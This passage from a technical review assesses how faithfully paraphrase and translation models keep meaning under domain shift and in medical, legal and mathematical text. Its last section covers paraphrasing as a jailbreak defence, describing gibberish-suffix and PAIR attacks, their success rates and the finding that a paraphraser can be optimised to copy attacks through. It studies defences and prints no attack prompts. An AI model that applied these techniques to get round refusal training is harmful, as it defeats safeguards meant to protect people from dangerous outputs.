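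Wang and colleagues attribute the suits to the frequency of "in a suit and tie" in the training data, where it is the 345th most common of more than 21 million distinct five-word sequences. They say the model falls back on common sequences when the input is new. They did not test this, for example by removing the phrase and retraining, but it is what the averaging argument predicts.

Faithfulness, as the term is used for certificates, is close to zero at these inputs. Whether the generator has also collapsed depends on how it chooses words. Wang and colleagues always took the most probable next word, so each input had one output. Drawing words at random from the same decoder would probably give several different captions, all unrelated to the input. A filter for dangerous requests might well classify them all as harmless, so variety among the outputs does not show that the paraphraser has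 captured the input's meaning.

The 28% acceptance on CHIA is an average over a thousand captions with one output each, and it may combine captions that the model handles reliably with others that it never gets right. If it were instead the faithfulness rate at a single input, dividing a certified failure rate of 0.3% by 28% would still limit the failure rate among faithful outputs to about 1.1%. The same division gives no useful limit for the Wikipedia sentences.

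### Measurements from translation models

Translation models have the same encoder-decoder design as these paraphrase models, and researchers have measured their behaviour on unfamiliar text more carefully. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English Transformer on medical text and tested it on software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source. The model hallucinated in 2% of translations of medical text and an average of 35% in the other domains. It translated a line of dialogue advising someone to be subtle as a sentence about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment.

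An older statistical system, which assembles translations from a table of phrases, hallucinated on only 4% of the unfamiliar sentences. Its translations of them were often bad too, but they were visibly broken. Müller and colleagues explain the difference much as above, saying that a neural translator is a language model conditioned on a representation of the source, and nothing in it forces the output to cover the source. They also checked that the test sentences were not simply harder by training the network on all five domains. Its average BLEU, a score out of 100 for the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation, rose from 11.7 to 35.4 on the four non-medical domains. Unknown words explain only part of the problem, since the software manuals had slightly more of them than the Koran or the subtitles, yet the network scored far higher on the manuals.

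In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied how the error spreads through a sentence. During training the decoder always receives the correct preceding words, but in use it receives its own, which may be wrong. They compared the probabilities a model gave to correct translations of unfamiliar sentences and to random sentences from the medical domain. The model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few words. After that the two were about equally probable, so a wrong start does not make the later words less probable. On familiar text the correct translation's advantage at the start was much larger, which makes a wrong start unlikely.

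Two of their experiments support this account. In the first, training on whole sampled translations instead of one correct word at a time cut the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. The second experiment tested a more thorough search for the most probable sentence. Keeping 50 candidate translations during the search instead of one raised the rate from 27% to 39% in the second version of the model without the new training, so the hallucinations do not result from too limited a search.

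### From one question site to another

Paraphrasers can also score lower on a new domain when the two domains are much closer than captions and an encyclopedia. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposable Neural Paraphrase Generation*, trained paraphrasers on WikiAnswers and tested them on Quora, and vice versa. Both sets contain everyday questions of similar length. On Quora, a Transformer that could copy words from its input scored 24.77 BLEU after training on Quora and 8.15 after training on WikiAnswers. On WikiAnswers, it scored 37.88 after training on WikiAnswers and 29.22 after training on Quora. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop on Quora to noise in WikiAnswers, which was collected automatically, whereas people labelled the Quora pairs.

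Their own model has two parts. One learns sentence patterns, such as turning "what is X's Y" into "what is the Y of X", and the other learns to reword the phrases that fill those patterns. The patterns carry over to new subjects better than the phrases do. For example, the full model reworded a question about the value of a 1961 US cent by changing the coin to a nickel. When restricted to sentence patterns, it asked how much a 1961 US cent is worth.

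In a new domain, the adapted model therefore keeps subject-specific phrases unchanged and rewords only the frame around them. It learns which words belong to the frame from sentences in the new domain, without needing paraphrases of them. After learning its paraphrases from WikiAnswers, it scored 16.98 on Quora, compared with 10.00 without the adaptation and 25.03 for the same design trained on Quora itself. Six people also ranked outputs for 120 questions from best (1) to worst (4), considering readability, accuracy and difference from the original. The mean rank was 1.79 for the adapted model, 3.13 for the unadapted one and 1.48 for the reference paraphrases.

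Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces diversity. A perturbation set built with it is more faithful to the original text but covers fewer wordings. Every paraphrase of a question about aspirin will keep the word "aspirin" rather than use "acetylsalicylic acid", a brand name or slang. This is a serious gap on technical text, because renaming the substance is one of the first things a person would try to get past a filter. Keeping the phrases also doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, a question asking whether there is any verified angel investor on Quora becomes one asking how many there are.

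### Copying, and why word-overlap scores reward it

At the extreme, a paraphraser that keeps phrases from its input returns the whole input unchanged. This output is faithful, but it is also a form of collapse, and the standard scores for paraphrasers do little to reveal it.

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE compare an output with one or more reference paraphrases. The reference for "How do I learn to cook quickly?" might be "How can I learn to cook quickly?", which shares six of its seven words with the original. A copy of the input gets credit for all six. "What is the fastest way to pick up cooking?" is a better example of paraphrasing, but it shares only one word with the reference.

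Mao and Lee compared the scores of copied input with those of the best published models. On Twitter, copying scored 65.26 BLEU and the best trained model scored 45.74. The copies still beat that model with the first 42% of each tweet removed. On Quora, copying scored higher on METEOR (38.60 against 33.6) and slightly lower on BLEU (41.59 against 43.54). It did badly on captions (19.0 against 44.0), because two people describing the same picture use fewer words in common. Mao and Lee suggest that the models may largely be copying or that the scores are unsuitable, and both can be true.

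Copying also makes the transfer results harder to interpret. In tests by Niu and colleagues, unchanged Quora questions scored 30.4 BLEU, more than any model in Li and colleagues' comparison, although the two papers prepared the text differently. Part of the adapted model's gain could therefore come from copying more words from the input. The human ranking is better evidence for the adapted model, since the judges also considered how much the output differed from the input.

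Scores that aim to measure meaning have the opposite weakness. They reward copying, because a sentence always means the same as itself. Kumar, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases*, trained a classifier to recognise paraphrases and ran it on the outputs of several models. It accepted 99.8% of plain copies of Quora questions, 87.7% of the outputs of their best model, and 27.0% of the outputs of an older system that forces its output into a given sentence structure. The older system turned a question about indispensable mobile apps into one about the best ways to lose weight. The averaging argument predicts stock questions of this kind, though here the system was working on familiar text.

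Wang and colleagues found that BLEU can also miss large differences in quality. Their plain Transformer and the variational autoencoder had nearly equal BLEU scores on captions (41.0 and 41.1), but raters who saw the reference pair accepted 45.6% of the Transformer's outputs and only 36.4% of the autoencoder's. A high BLEU score on familiar text is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness and almost no evidence of coverage.

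### What pretraining changed

Later paraphrasers start from a language model already trained on a large and varied body of text, so few English sentences are as unfamiliar to them as Wikipedia was to the caption model. Niu and colleagues started with T5, a pretrained model from Google, and trained it to reconstruct sentences after they had deleted some of the words and shuffled the rest. To prevent copying, they block a random half of the input's pairs of adjacent words each time the model generates a paraphrase. When the model produces the first word of a blocked pair, it cannot produce the second immediately afterwards.

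They also proposed a score that gives copies nothing. With B for the similarity in meaning between input and output, as a language model measures it, and s for their BLEU overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

BERT-iBLEU = 5 / (4/B + 1/(1 − s)).

An output with B = 0.9 and s = 0.3 scores 0.85. As s approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit, so the score goes to zero. In head-to-head comparisons of paraphrases, this score agreed with human preferences 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU.

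By this measure, the change of domain lowered the model's scores only slightly. On Quora, it scored 83.1 out of 100 after training on Quora sentences and 82.5 after training on ParaNMT. On ParaNMT, it scored 78.0 after training there and 76.8 after training on Quora. Pretraining alone does not explain the result, because CorruptLM, a rival method that Niu and colleagues rebuilt on another pretrained model, scored 39.7 on ParaNMT after training on Quora.

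This is the best result for trained paraphrasers under a change of domain, but it is limited evidence about faithfulness. Human raters compared only the versions trained and tested on the same dataset, so the cross-domain figures rest on the automatic score. Both datasets contain fairly ordinary English. The rule against copying may also do harm on technical text, where many terms are fixed pairs of words. For example, it can prevent the model from writing "chloride" after "sodium".

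Liu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *ParaMac*, took a similar approach with T5. They used software to generate paraphrases for 10,000 sentences from books, trained a general paraphraser on them, and applied it to Quora and to captions without further training. It beat earlier unsupervised methods by 9.1 BLEU points on Quora and 3.3 on captions. Fine-tuning on pairs from each dataset raised the improvement to 18.0 and 4.6 points, so it still helped considerably, at least on Quora. Some of that extra gain may only reflect a closer match to the references' typical wording.

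Recent work on technical text mostly adds more domains instead of testing models outside them. *Sci-LoRA* (Cheng, Gong and Eldardiry, 2025) fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter language model to explain scientific abstracts to lay readers. The system has a small add-on module for each of twelve domains and weights each module by 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the input and typical texts of that domain. If a text is far from all twelve, every domain module gets a small weight, and the output depends mostly on the original model and a general module. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not support domains without training data. Its task is also looser than paraphrase. In one of their examples, a specific influenza protein becomes "flu virus", which helps a lay reader but would be an unfaithful rewording for any classifier whose answer depends on the protein.

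A defender might respond by fine-tuning a paraphraser on the technical field of concern, such as chemistry. Translation research suggests that this could make the paraphraser less reliable on other text, which an attacker is free to send. In *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026), a model's BLEU score on general text fell from 33.9 to between 15.1 and 7.0 after fine-tuning on a single domain, depending on how the vocabulary was built. The losses were largest when the rules for splitting words into pieces were derived from the new domain alone.

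Translation models still hallucinate under domain shift. In *Progressive Translation* (2023), a model writes intermediate versions before the final translation. Hallucinations were still more pronounced on unfamiliar domains, and the version of the method with the higher BLEU score did not hallucinate less than the simpler one. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial translators and general language models on pandemic-related text in 36 languages. Quality was good for widely spoken languages. For a few with very little training text, such as Dinka, some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating from English, and language models sometimes turned conversational medical sentences into entirely invented ones, often with religious themes. If religious texts make up much of what those models were trained on in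 such languages, the models may be falling back on their training text when the input is unfamiliar.

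## Large language models as paraphrasers of technical and unusual text

General-purpose language models are trained on medical notes, statutes, proofs and program code, among other text. Their paraphrases are seldom unrelated to the input. Their errors are usually smaller, such as a dropped condition or a reversed relation, and these do the most damage in technical text.

### Refusals, near-copies and indirect checks

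Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for five paraphrases of every question they took from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The questions cover school science, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, which include law and mathematics. The model refused to paraphrase 31 of the 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety mechanisms. That is about 0.06%, although the paper gives the rate as less than 0.0004%. (Its counts for the separate benchmarks add up to 52,966 questions and 13 refusals, which would make the rate about 0.02%.) In Choi's *RoParQ* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to paraphrase two of about 31,600 questions because of sexual content.

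A low refusal rate shows that the model returned text, but not that the text kept the original meaning. Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks to future work and relied on indirect evidence. They gave all the wordings to 34 language models and counted how many different answers each model gave to the same question. The count rose steadily as they added paraphrases, and adding them in reverse order produced nearly the same curves. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. They take these results as a sign that the paraphrases vary the wording and keep the meaning. But paraphrases that changed the meaning would also produce more varied answers, and the equal accuracy shows only that the first and fifth paraphrases are about equally good or bad. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Without a direct check, we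 can't tell how much of that drop came from errors in the paraphrases.

The choice of questions also made the task easier. Lunardi and colleagues excluded GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because its technical content made paraphrase evaluation "impractical". They also excluded the main mathematics and code benchmarks for reasons of format and focus. Choi dropped questions shorter than ten words because even minor rewording can change their meaning.

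*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness more directly. Several models were told to reword the factual questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark in confusing ways without changing their meaning. DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning 96.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 96.0%, but Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model from the same family, did so only 64.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, so it graded its own work. It may be slightly lenient, since it accepted 87% of the outputs of a paraphraser that Yu and colleagues had trained, while people who checked a sample accepted 83%.

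Qwen3-8B had the highest faithfulness, 98.7%, largely because it changed the text so little. Only 5% of its paraphrases passed the threshold for high diversity, compared with 55% of DeepSeek-V3's. A perturbation set built with Qwen3-8B would be faithful but have poor coverage, much like one built with the older models that copied their input.

### Why technical text leaves less room for rewording

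Ordinary prose contains redundant information, so a reader can often work out the meaning despite one badly chosen word. In technical text, a number, unit, negation, quantifier, defined term or variable name may carry information that appears nowhere else in the sentence. A language model generates words that are probable in context, so its paraphrase may sound natural but change the meaning.

Researchers have listed what a paraphrase must preserve in particular fields. For clinical questions, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) requires that severity, timing, side of the body, numerical values, negations and degree of certainty stay the same. For legal text, Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, instead made 373 tiny edits that change the legal force of sentences from Quebec statutes. The edits include swapping "must" and "may", "before" and "after", or the insurer and the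 insured, and changing "all" to "some". On average, they leave 93% of the words unchanged.

The following examples apply these lists to three sentences:

- Medicine: "Mild weakness of the left arm for two days; stroke not excluded."
- Law: "The insurer may cancel the policy if the insured has not paid within 30 days after notice."
- Mathematics: "If k divides both m and n, then k divides m + n", where all three are positive whole numbers.

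| Field | Rewording | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient's left arm has been slightly weak for two days, and a stroke remains possible. | Yes |
| Medicine | Mild left-sided weakness for two days; stroke not excluded. | No. The leg may now be weak too. |
| Medicine | Mild weakness of the left arm for two days; stroke ruled out. | No. The negation is gone. |
| Law | If the insured has not paid within 30 days after notice, the insurer is entitled to cancel the policy. | Yes |
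| Law | The insurer will cancel the policy if the insured has not paid within 30 days after notice. | No. A permission has become a commitment. |
| Law | The insurer may cancel the policy if the insured has not paid within a month after notice. | No. A month can have 28 or 31 days. |
| Mathematics | k divides m + n whenever it divides both m and n. | Yes |
| Mathematics | k divides both m and n exactly when it divides m + n. | No. 3 divides 1 + 2 but neither 1 nor 2. |
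| Mathematics | If k is divisible by both m and n, then k is divisible by m + n. | No. 6 is divisible by 2 and 3 but not by 5. |

All the unsafe versions are grammatical, and most are closer to the original wording than the safe ones are. Sometimes it's impossible to tell from the sentence alone whether a rewording is safe. Replacing "the insured" with "the policyholder" is harmless if the contract uses the two terms interchangeably, but wrong if the contract also insures the policyholder's spouse. A paraphraser that receives only that clause can't tell which is the case. Similarly, renaming a variable in program code is safe if every occurrence changes, but a paraphraser will miss any occurrence in a part of the program it never saw.

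### Errors in mathematics

The mathematical example with "exactly when" is modelled on a mistake that GPT-4o made. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword theorems that had been verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs. They requested up to eight kinds of rewording for each theorem, such as changing the notation, the order or a logical connective. Two annotators examined 15 of the rewordings with a new connective and found 7 of them wrong. In all 7, GPT-4o had turned a one-way implication into an "if and only if" statement.

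GPT-4o also turned "0 divides n" into "n ÷ 0", which is undefined. It sometimes dropped the condition limiting a theorem to a particular kind of number, which could make a true statement false.

Thomas and Thomas flagged 11 of the 366 items (3%) in the first version of their dataset. The error rate for connectives was 47%, though with only 15 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 73%. The 3% is probably an underestimate, because the flagging method catches only rewordings that most of a panel of language models mark as false, so it misses errors that leave the statement true. Even so, the two figures suggest that the errors are concentrated in rewordings of connectives.

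The problem appears milder in longer mathematical text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged paraphrases of step-by-step reasoning equivalent to the originals in 98 of 100 cases for science, 93 for mathematics and 92 for logic. Manual inspection of the discrepancies found that the mathematical and logical arguments were more intricate and that paraphrasing occasionally lost a nuance. Mathematics and logic were only five or six cases below science.

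Some high percentages in this literature measure how often people agree with an automatic filter, not how often the paraphraser was faithful. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that people who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and paraphrases agreed with its filter at rates from 92.4% for school mathematics problems to 98.0% for TruthfulQA. Agreement would be just as high if half of the paraphrases were unfaithful and the filter correctly rejected them.

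### Errors in medicine and law

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small open models rephrase hospital notes. They then used Gemini 2.5 to break a sample of the originals and rephrasings into single factual claims. Precision is the share of the rephrasing's claims that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's claims that the rephrasing keeps.

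| Model and input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), whole notes | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), notes over 2,000 words | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), long notes in chunks | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral (7B), whole notes | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Mistral (7B), notes over 2,000 words | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Mistral (7B), long notes in chunks | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The models left out far more facts than they invented. Llama dropped about seven in ten of the facts in a long note. Splitting the note into chunks of about 150 words restored most of the missing facts but lowered precision, because the model filled gaps with plausible claims when the relevant context was in another chunk. A researcher with a background in medical informatics sorted a sample of the errors. The most common error was misreading the clinical context, followed by wrong measurements, confused dates and invented claims.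 In some cases a model misread shorthand and reported a blood pressure as a breathing rate.

How much the losses matter depends on the task. Classifiers that predicted death in hospital worked about as well on the rephrased notes as on the originals, but classifiers that assigned diagnostic codes from a set of about 8,000 scored 4% to 10% lower. Because the same rewording can be faithful enough for one classifier but not for another, a certificate should use a standard of faithfulness that suits its classifier.

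Liu and colleagues obtained these figures with models of seven to eight billion parameters. They chose models of this size because hospitals can run them privately, and asked them for "high-quality" text instead of a strict paraphrase. They found similar results with two other open models but did not test frontier models.

*PSF-Med* (2026) covers a larger model and much shorter text. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases for each of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays, and a language model acting as judge kept an average of 3.5 per question, which implies a loss of 30% to 42%. Some of the rejected paraphrases may have been acceptable, since a second judge disagreed with the first on about 8% of a sample. The judge rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used a negation. Negation is risky in yes-or-no questions because it can reverse the correct answer, as when "Is there fluid in the lung?" becomes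 "Is the lung free of fluid?"

The legal evidence concerns simplification, which permits more change than paraphrase. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) introduced a collection of 297 sentences from French-language insurance documents. GPT-4 Turbo simplified them, and five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each version preserved the legal meaning. Baral re-analysed the ratings and found that three of the students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34. For 63% of the sentences, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Omission was the most frequent error, as in the hospital notes. A faithfulness rate for legal text would need a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable loss of meaning, and these raters were far from agreeing on one.

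### The kinds of rewording that go wrong

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, argues that a yes-or-no label for paraphrases does not show which linguistic change preserved or altered the meaning. For example, removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice, while "Avoid procrastination" keeps it in entirely different words. Wahle classifies paraphrases by the type of change, such as a substituted word or a different sentence structure, and reports that even advanced models struggle at this level of detail.

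*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested five types of paraphrase separately. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrote short descriptions of everyday situations, each time only changing the prepositions, replacing words with synonyms, or changing the grammatical voice, formality or dialect. People then checked 4,452 of the paraphrases and counted one as valid only if it made just the requested change, kept the meaning and sounded natural.

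Both models did well on prepositions and fairly well on synonyms. When they had to switch sentences between active and passive voice, only about 33% of GPT-4o's outputs and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. More than half of the errors were failures to follow the instruction, such as adding a synonym or restructuring the sentence without changing its voice, so these rates don't measure faithfulness. But the models also deleted relevant content, which affects the meaning.

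In the results from theorems, X-ray questions and everyday descriptions, models are fairly reliable when they replace a word. They are less reliable when they restate how the parts of a sentence relate, by negating the sentence, reversing who does what to whom, or changing the connective.

Models mostly avoid the harder types of paraphrase when the prompt doesn't specify a type. Chataigner and colleagues also collected paraphrases without restricting the type and sorted them with automatic rules. Most were synonym substitutions or shifts to a formal style, and few switched between active and passive voice. The rules often misclassify, so these proportions are approximate. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, the prompt told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations. Such habits and instructions keep paraphrases faithful but limit the range of wordings they cover, and an attacker can still use a negated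 or passive wording. A defender who asks for more varied paraphrases to cover these wordings should expect more errors.

Chataigner and colleagues also found that 98% of inputs received at least one valid synonym paraphrase, although only 62% of all the synonym paraphrases were valid. Someone writing a test question needs only one good paraphrase, but a perturbation set includes every output, so the 62% is the relevant figure for a certificate.

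### Other languages, dialects and damaged text

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had native speakers check Claude Opus 4.6's paraphrases of 300 sentences from news, children's articles and travel guides. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer and stronger than most of the models above. The speakers accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases without changes, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. Most corrections changed one to three words.

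The lower figures for Russian and Serbian have several possible causes. Claude wrote the paraphrases in English and then translated them, so some errors may come from translation. The speakers also rejected sentences that kept the meaning but sounded unnatural, and the two Serbian speakers agreed less often than the English pair did. Still, under the same procedure, speakers rejected about seven times as many paraphrases in Serbian as in English, even though the text was ordinary and an automatic filter had already removed the worst candidates.

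There is less evidence on dialect. Chataigner and colleagues had the models rewrite standard English into African American English, and DeepSeek changed 22% of the words while GPT-4o changed 5%. They did not test whether a model can paraphrase a sentence written by a speaker of the dialect, which a deployed system would have to do.

None of these studies measures faithfulness on program code, on text that mixes languages, or on misspelled or encoded text, so their figures should not be applied to such inputs. In encoded text, for instance, changing one character may change or destroy the message, so a paraphraser would have to decode the text before rewording it.

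### Errors that read well

Broad training has clearly helped. None of these studies reports an error like the caption model's "man in a suit and tie", and a capable model keeps the meaning of ordinary English questions about 96% of the time. Many of the measurements involve models that newer ones have replaced, so current error rates may be lower.

The remaining errors are harder to notice. It takes some mathematics to see what is wrong with "exactly when", whereas anyone can see that a sentence about a cell phone is not a paraphrase of one about democracy. Thomas and Thomas found four incorrect paraphrases among the 129 groups of problems in MathCheck, a published benchmark whose creators had checked its paraphrases only for fluency. Removing the four moved GPT-4o from second to last among the four models compared, because it had given the expected answers to the faulty questions while other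 models had given different ones.

Some researchers now build stricter checks into the paraphrasing itself. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rewords each mathematics problem repeatedly until all the numbers match the original. This check catches a lost digit but would accept "at most 5" in place of "at least 5". *CombEval* (2026) applies a stricter check to counting problems. It translates each rewording back into a formal problem and accepts the rewording only after a check with a solver. This works because every problem in the set has a formal version, which a clinical note does not. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, infers from an average embedding similarity of about 0.94 that medical meaning is unchanged, although changing one word can reverse the meaning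 and leave such scores almost the same.

Even a 4% error rate can reduce the number of inputs certified. Suppose each rewording has a 96% chance of being faithful, independently of the others, and a good classifier changes its answer on every unfaithful one. A scheme that needs seven unanimous votes would then certify only 0.96⁷, or 75%, of the inputs it should. With a list of 25 rewordings, the length used in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, the chance that all are faithful is 0.96²⁵, or 36%.

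The errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster on inputs with a one-way condition, a negation or a defined term, most lists will contain no errors and a few will contain many. The system would then certify more ordinary inputs and fewer technical ones than this calculation implies.

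## What paraphrasers do with text written to attack a model

Unlike the people who wrote the clinical notes, theorems and quiz questions in these studies, attackers have a reason to make a paraphraser fail. The evidence on hostile text comes mainly from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a chatbot to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Paraphrasers treat two kinds of jailbreak very differently. Some jailbreaks attach a string of apparent gibberish, found by an optimisation program, to a plainly harmful request. Others are fluent prose, often placing the request within a story or giving the model a role to play.

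Most of this research treats paraphrasing as a defence. The system rewords each prompt before the protected model sees it, in the hope of disrupting the attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the protected model answers. This rate is only indirect evidence of what the paraphraser did, because an attack can fail when the paraphraser drops the gibberish, refuses the task or writes something unrelated.

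### Removing an optimised string

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, to paraphrase harmful requests with gibberish strings attached, and gave the paraphrases to three open models of about seven billion parameters.

| Protected model | Attack, not paraphrased | Attack, paraphrased | Harmful request with no attack |
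|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack (last column), so removing the string could hardly help, and paraphrasing looks much less effective there than on the other two models. On those two, paraphrasing brought the success rate back to about its level without the string.

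These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the attack survived. Let k be the share of paraphrases that keep whatever makes the attack work. Suppose that those succeed as often as the original attack, at rate a, and that the rest succeed as often as the bare request, at rate b. The success rate after paraphrasing is then

ka + (1 − k)b.

For Guanaco, 0.33 = 0.96k + 0.31(1 − k), which gives k = 3%. For Vicuna, k is zero. No value of k fits Alpaca, because its 88% success rate after paraphrasing is lower than both a, the rate with the attack, and b, the rate with the bare request. Some of ChatGPT's outputs must therefore have been neither the attack nor the bare request.

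Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. This rule would count a muddled reply as a success, so the percentages are approximate. ChatGPT usually reworded the harmful request and ignored the string. On Vicuna, paraphrasing never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

### Refusals, answers and copies

The figure for Alpaca is low because ChatGPT sometimes recognised a request as harmful and did not paraphrase it. Jain and colleagues see this as a possible second benefit of the defence, since an attack has to get past the safety training of both the paraphraser and the protected model. For a certificate, however, a refusal is just another stock sentence in place of the prompt.

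ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. This happened with harmless instructions, which Jain and colleagues had included to measure how much the defence lowered the quality of responses. The protected model, Vicuna, then received the answer as if a user had typed it, and replied by thanking the user for the information. The researchers suspect that such cases contributed to the drop in quality, which was about 10% to 15%.

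Translation models can make the same mistake. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on translating questions, with added text telling them to answer the questions instead. Performance was much worse when the text was in English, the language the models were trained on most. The test counted any output with a question mark as a translation, a crude rule that still separates most answers from most questions.

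Jain and colleagues confirmed that someone with full access to a paraphraser can optimise an input so that the paraphraser copies it instead of rewording it.

Refusals remain a problem with newer models. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models were asked to edit social media posts written by people, and they sometimes refused when a post contained hate speech or other offensive content. The researchers used another model to find these refusals and excluded them from the analysis, which is reasonable in a study of opinion. A deployed defence can't exclude the prompts its paraphraser refuses, because they are often the ones that matter most.

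In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) call it self-defeating to ask a safety-trained model to rephrase harmful requests, because the model refuses or distorts them. They instead paraphrased the requests by translating each one into another language and back with ordinary translation software, which has no safety filter. The very low refusal rates on benchmark questions are therefore weak evidence of what a paraphraser would do with a jailbreak.

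### Choosing a transformation for each prompt

The vote over rewordings described earlier comes from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), by Ji, Hou and colleagues. The protected model rewrites each prompt itself, using seven transformations: it can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate into French, summarise, paraphrase, or reformat the text under headings. It then responds to ten transformed copies, and the system returns one of the responses on the winning side of the vote.

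A small network reads each prompt and assigns a probability to each transformation. During training, it is rewarded when the protected model refuses a transformed attack prompt or correctly carries out a transformed ordinary instruction. The reward for attack prompts favours transformations that leave the harmful request recognisable but remove whatever kept the model from refusing it. This reward doesn't depend on whether the rest of the prompt is preserved.

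The network learned to favour large changes (summarising and reformatting) for attack prompts and very small ones (correcting spelling and changing tense) for ordinary instructions. The perturbation set therefore stays close to the original on ordinary text but moves further away on text that resembles an attack. Measuring faithfulness on ordinary instructions would give a good result that did not apply to attack prompts.

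The choice of model also matters. Ji and colleagues found that Llama 2 sometimes copied its whole input, including the formatting, instead of transforming it, so they changed the input format to prevent this.

### Meaning read into gibberish

ChatGPT mostly ignored the gibberish strings, while Vicuna often turned them into instructions. Ji and colleagues examined 100 of Vicuna's paraphrases of gibberish attacks. In 83, the harmful request came with an intelligible extra instruction, most often about the format or programming language of the reply. In the other 17, the string had disappeared.

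To test whether these instructions reflected what the strings had meant to the model, they showed human evaluators the model's response to one attack prompt, together with paraphrases of several prompts that contained the same harmful request but different strings. The evaluators had to pick the paraphrase of the prompt that had produced the response, and they were right 74% of the time. They were right 68% of the time with summaries and 62% with spelling-corrected versions.

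The 74% figure is more impressive if evaluators had more candidates to choose from. The main text describes two candidates, but the examples given to the evaluators have three and four. If evaluators guessed whenever they could not tell, 74% would mean that they recognised the right paraphrase in 48% of cases with two candidates and 65% with four. Either way, they did better than chance. This may be partly because the strings contain some ordinary words, such as "poem", that can carry over into both the response and the paraphrase.

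The paraphrases did not reproduce what made the strings effective. When the system voted over ten paraphrases, the attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% to 12%, so for most prompts at least half of the paraphrases led to a refusal. If the strings had worked through their meaning to Vicuna, the paraphrases should have worked too. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) similarly reports that rewriting optimised gibberish as coherent text generally weakened its effect on refusals, but not its effect on the language of the reply.

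It is hard to say whether Vicuna's paraphrases of gibberish were faithful, because the answer depends on whose reading is the standard. A human reader sees a request followed by noise, so by that reading the 17 paraphrases without the string are faithful and the other 83 add something nobody wrote. Judged by what the string conveyed to the model, many of the 83 are faithful and the 17 leave something out. A report that gave a single faithfulness rate for such inputs would have to specify which reading it used.

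GPT-3.5 Turbo also rated the paraphrases as more coherent than the gibberish prompts they came from, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.1. It rated harmful requests with no gibberish string at 4.4.

### Fluent attacks in the 2024 tests

A fluent attack has no odd string for a paraphraser to drop. Ji and colleagues tested several fluent attacks, including PAIR, which uses a language model to write its prompts. The table below shows their results for Vicuna. The first three columns of figures give the attack success rate over 50 harmful requests, so each request counts for two percentage points. The last column gives how often the model met the requirements of ordinary instructions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase.

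| Transformation | Gibberish | PAIR, written for the undefended model | PAIR, aimed at the defended system | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| Spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 68% | 42.9% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 64% | 40.7% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
| Chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |
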